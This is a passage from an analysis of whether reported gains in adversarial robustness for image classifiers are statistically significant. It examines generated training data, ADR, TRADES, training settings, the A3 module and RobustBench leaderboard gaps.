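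The gain from DDPM images is 16 times the seed standard deviation, so chance can't explain it. The paper's headline gain is even larger, at 8.96 points. A WRN-70-16 reached 66.10% with 100 million DDPM images, up from 57.14% without them. That difference is 13 standard errors even if the two models' errors were unrelated. Some of it may come from longer training, since the 66.10% model trained for 2,000 epochs instead of the usual 400. With one million images and the usual schedule, the gain was 6.44 points.

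Generated images also helped on other datasets, by 3.46 points on CIFAR-100, 4.07 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 5.10 on TinyImageNet and only 0.86 on ImageNet. Sampling error on 50,000 images can't explain the ImageNet gain, but nobody seems to have measured how much the results of this kind of ImageNet training vary between seeds, so that gain is less certain than the others.

The gain from Gaussian samples is harder to judge. Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of each class's 5,000 training images and drew new images from it. These images are extremely blurry, so it would be surprising if they helped. The gain of 0.93 points is right at the threshold, and it is the best result from several mixing proportions. Picking the best of five equally good settings would raise the result by about 0.45 points on average. However, every proportion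 of original images from 50% to 90% gave some improvement, which a single lucky run would not produce. It is still unclear whether the gain is real, but a few more runs at the best proportion would probably settle the question.

VDVAE's gain has the same weakness. Correcting for five image sources raises the threshold to 1.33 points, which BigGAN's gain would still exceed. It would fall short if the correction also counted about ten mixing proportions for each source, which raises the threshold to almost 2 points. Gowal and colleagues themselves call only the StyleGAN2 and DDPM gains significant.

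### Repeated runs on both sides

ADR, which trains on softened labels, has the clearest result in this section. Across the five runs per method that Wu and colleagues list, ADR averaged 2.3 points higher than PGD adversarial training, and its worst run beat the best baseline run by 1.93 points. Welch's test gives a $t$ of about 21.

Those runs were tested only against a 100-step PGD attack. Under AutoAttack, Wu and colleagues compare single models, and the gain in robust accuracy is 1.57 points (from 48.81% to 50.38%) rather than 2.3. This is still about twice what the choice of seeds and test images could plausibly produce.

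The gain depends much more on what else is in the training recipe. Wu and colleagues also combined ADR with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, two common additions. The table shows what ADR added under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

| Network and training | Without ADR (%) | With ADR (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 48.81 | 50.38 | +1.57 |
| ResNet-18, PGD, last epoch | 43.19 | 47.18 | +3.99 |
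| ResNet-18, PGD with both additions | 50.72 | 51.18 | +0.46 |
| WRN-34-10, PGD with both additions | 55.01 | 55.26 | +0.25 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES with both additions | 51.25 | 50.59 | −0.66 |

The last three differences could all be due to chance. A reader who already uses both additions has little reason to expect a gain from ADR on CIFAR-10, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. On CIFAR-100, ADR still added 0.87 to 1.14 points in the same three settings.

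The second row shows that the size of a gain depends on early stopping. ADR reduces robust overfitting, so it helps most when training runs to the end. A paper that compared only final weights could report a gain of four points for a method that adds 1.6 points over an early-stopped baseline.

#### Twenty-one methods with three seeds each

Pan and Yao trained all their methods in one codebase, which removes many differences in settings. On CIFAR-10, the top seven methods are within 1.05 points of each other under AutoAttack. PGD training with weight averaging leads with 50.49%, followed by the single-step methods NuAT (50.10%), LIET (49.99%) and FGSM-PGI (49.89%).

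Across seeds, the top seven methods have a pooled standard deviation of 0.15 points, so two averages of three runs have to differ by 0.27 points to be significant on these test images. The leader beats each of the others by more than that. Correcting for the 21 pairs raises the threshold to about 0.47 points, and the leader's margin over LIET is still large enough, but its margin over NuAT is not. The order of the three single-step methods is unclear at both thresholds.

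NuAT did not keep its second place on harder datasets. It came last of 21 methods on CIFAR-100, at 14.41 ± 3.29%, and last on Tiny-ImageNet too. LIET held up much better. Pan and Yao note that it beat PGD training with weight averaging on Tiny-ImageNet, by 19.88% to 19.77%, but with three runs each, that difference gives a $t$ of only 1.0.

The choice of baseline affects LIET's measured gain far more than the seeds do. LIET scores 5.66 points higher than PGD training without weight averaging, which reached only 44.33%, but 0.50 points lower than PGD training with weight averaging. Both differences are statistically significant.

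### Does TRADES beat early-stopped PGD training?

Rice and colleagues argued in 2020 that early stopping alone could match nearly all recent improvements on PGD training, including TRADES. Their early-stopped PGD model had a robust error of 43.2%, while the TRADES paper had reported 43.4%. When they trained TRADES themselves, they got 44.1%.

The comparison doesn't show that PGD training and TRADES perform equally well. With only one run of each, a difference of 0.2 points is compatible with a true advantage of about a point for PGD training or of more than half a point for TRADES. Rice and colleagues also used the test images to choose the best epoch of each run, which makes both models look better than they are. Their warning that TRADES had benefited from early stopping was still sound, because their TRADES model had an error of 50.6% when trained to the end.

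Later experiments point to a real advantage for TRADES. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained both methods with the same settings and measured these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Network | Weight decay | PGD training (%) | TRADES (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 | +2.22 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 | +1.64 |
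| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 49.03 | 51.18 | +2.15 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 53.26 | 54.22 | +0.96 |

Weight decay is a penalty that pulls weights toward zero during training. Each row compares single runs, but the four differences average 1.74 points, about nine times the standard error of that average. Together with the two gains over Gowal and colleagues' repeated baselines, this makes the advantage of TRADES one of the better-supported results in the field.

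The same table suggests why Rice and colleagues saw no advantage for TRADES. According to Pang and colleagues, the original TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. Comparing TRADES at 0.0002 with PGD training at 0.0005 reverses the order, putting PGD training ahead by 1.25 points on the smaller network and 2.08 on the larger one.

### Settings can matter more than methods

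Pang and colleagues also found that raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 49.45% to 56.60% under a ten-step PGD attack, and from 46.43% to 52.19% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy rose by only 0.20 points, so a researcher who tuned weight decay on clean images would hardly have noticed a difference.

Of the 21 published methods whose settings Pang and colleagues list, four used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Suppose a group trains a new method that does not improve robustness with 0.0005, and copies its baseline from a paper that used 0.0002. Judging by the smaller network above, the method would appear to gain about 3.5 points. Repeating both trainings ten times would only make this false gain look more certain.

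Other settings have effects of similar size. Using the Adam optimiser instead of ordinary gradient descent with momentum lowered a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy by 4.5 points. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 without adjusting the learning rate lowered a WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD by 6.4 points.

Gradually raising the learning rate or the attack strength at the start of training made almost no difference to robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues tried six ways of doing this. The AutoAttack accuracies for those six and the default have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, about what different seeds alone would give for a ResNet-18.

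Label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less certain labels, falls in between. Its gains of 0.25 to 0.81 points were too small to judge individually, but all eight smoothed models, four for each of two networks, beat their baseline. The average gain was 0.55 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, so label smoothing probably helps a little. Several single runs at neighbouring settings can together provide decent evidence if they agree, although all eight comparisons here depend heavily on just two baseline runs.

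### A new method without repeated runs

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a small module, A3, that rescales a network's internal signals. During training, A3 also produces a deliberately worse version of the signals, and the network learns to do better than that version. They tested A3 with three training methods, two networks and three datasets, and compared it with seven earlier modules. Their main tables give one figure for each setting, without a measure of spread.

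On CIFAR-10, A3 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.41 to 3.44 points over the same network without a module. It also improved on the baseline by at least 0.87 points in all 12 settings on other datasets, and this pattern is too consistent to be explained by random seeds.

A3's lead over other methods is much less certain. Across the 18 settings, its median gain was 2.1 points over the plain baseline but only 0.7 over the strongest rival module. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, three of its leads were between 0.10 and 0.31 points, too small to show which method is better. Gonçalves and colleagues write that A3 achieves the highest AutoAttack scores with all three training methods, but a rival module, EMFF, scored 0.92 and 0.66 points higher in two of the Tiny-ImageNet settings.

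A3's weak baseline casts more doubt on its gain than the missing error bars do. PGD training with a ResNet-18 reached 44.28% in this paper, compared with 48.51% for Pang and colleagues and 48.81% for Wu and colleagues. Adding A3 raised it to 47.28%, still below both plain baselines. On the WRN-34-10, A3's 51.62% is also below plain baselines of 52.19% and 52.12%. The description of the training mentions no early stopping, and Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 baseline fell to 43.19% by its last epoch, so robust overfitting may explain A3's low starting point. If so, much of A3's gain could disappear against a baseline stopped at a better epoch, as much of ADR's did.

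Second, Gonçalves and colleagues switched the module off in a trained ResNet-18. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 58.66% to 51.56%, but AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 47.28% to 46.72%. The module adds 7.1 points against the weaker attack and 0.56 against the stronger one, which suggests that it mostly makes the gradients less useful to PGD. Most of the AutoAttack gain over the baseline must come from the changed training. Both tests used the same weights, so variation between training seeds does not affect this comparison.

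Gonçalves and colleagues also compared eight formulas for the scaling and concluded that theirs significantly outperforms the others. Under AutoAttack, it led the next best by 0.40 points. The eight results have a standard deviation of 0.37 points, and seeds alone would give a spread at least this large about 6% of the time. The PGD results support the claim much more strongly, but PGD is a less reliable test here than AutoAttack.

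Published results can also contain transcription errors, which error bars don't account for. For the larger network on CIFAR-10, the paper lists the same seven accuracies, to the second decimal, for the rival module RiFT under TRADES and under MART. One of the two rows is almost certainly a copying mistake.

### How far apart are neighbours on the leaderboard?

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 models for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit. When the models are ranked by their best known robust accuracy, 66 of the 98 neighbouring pairs are less than 0.5 points apart and 82 are less than one point apart. Among the 74 models above 50%, the median gap between neighbours is 0.23 points, or 23 of the 10,000 test images. A lead of that size is significant only if the two models disagree on at most 137 images.

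Scores are especially close in the middle of the table, where the 21 models from rank 38 to rank 58 lie within 2.06 points of each other. A change of half a point could therefore move one of them by several places.

Neighbours usually differ in architecture or training data as well as in method, so even a significant gap would not show which method is better. A few pairs share both the architecture and the amount of added data:

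| Shared set-up | Robust accuracies (%) | Lead (images) | Most discordant images allowed | Chance of such a gap from seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 67.73 and 67.31 | 42 | 459 (4.6%) | 27% |
| WRN-28-10, 1 million synthetic images | 61.04 and 60.73 | 31 | 250 (2.5%) | 42% |
| WRN-34-10, no added images | 58.04 and 57.81 | 23 | 137 (1.4%) | 55% |
| WRN-34-10, no added images | 56.26 and 56.17 | 9 | 21 (0.2%) | 81% |

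The last column assumes a seed standard deviation of 0.27 points. In the first pair, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* leads *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. At the discordance rates estimated earlier (5 to 22%), this lead just misses significance and the other three fall far short, so all four comparisons are undecided.

RobustBench offers many of the models for download in its Model Zoo, so anyone with a graphics processor could take one pair and count the images that only one of the two models classifies correctly under attack in about a day.

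Larger gaps on the leaderboard are informative. Seven models that use the WRN-34-10 architecture and no added images score between 56.17% and 58.04%. The next such model scores 53.51%, which is 2.66 points below the group. That gap is too large to be explained by any seed spread measured so far on the full test set, and so is the 1.87-point gap between the group's best and worst models. But adjacent models within the group differ by at most 0.68 points. The leaderboard can therefore separate a stronger group from a weaker one, but it can't reliably order the methods within the stronger group.

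### Gains that a stronger attack reversed

For some leaderboard entries, AutoAttack's figure and the best known one disagree about whether a method helps at all. Three entries modify a model that has its own place on the leaderboard:

| Modification | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain by best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse added to a WRN-94-16 | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse added to a RaWRN-70-16 | +1.01 | −2.13 |
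| Neural ODE block added to a WRN-70-16 | +4.70 | −2.36 |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that removes small variations in the network's internal signals. The lower figures come from attacks that replace this operation with a smoother one when they compute gradients. For the neural ODE model, which adds a block based on differential equations, RobustBench used images altered to fool the original network.

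The first MeanSparse model's lead under AutoAttack is not evidence of greater robustness, although by AutoAttack alone the model would top the leaderboard. The lead of 157 images would pass McNemar's test however many discordant images there were, and the seed can't have caused it, because the two models share their trained weights. The negative values in the last column are less certain than they look, since the original models may not have been tested against equally well-adapted attacks. These values are enough to withdraw the claimed gains, but they don't prove that the modifications reduce robustness.

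Gonçalves and colleagues' tests reversed the 2021 results for CAS and CIFS, two modules that suppress the parts of a network's signals that attacks exploit most. Both modules scored below the plain baseline under AutoAttack in all 18 settings, by 0.63 to 2.13 points on CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step PGD attack, however, they beat the baseline in nine of the 12 CIFAR-10 comparisons.
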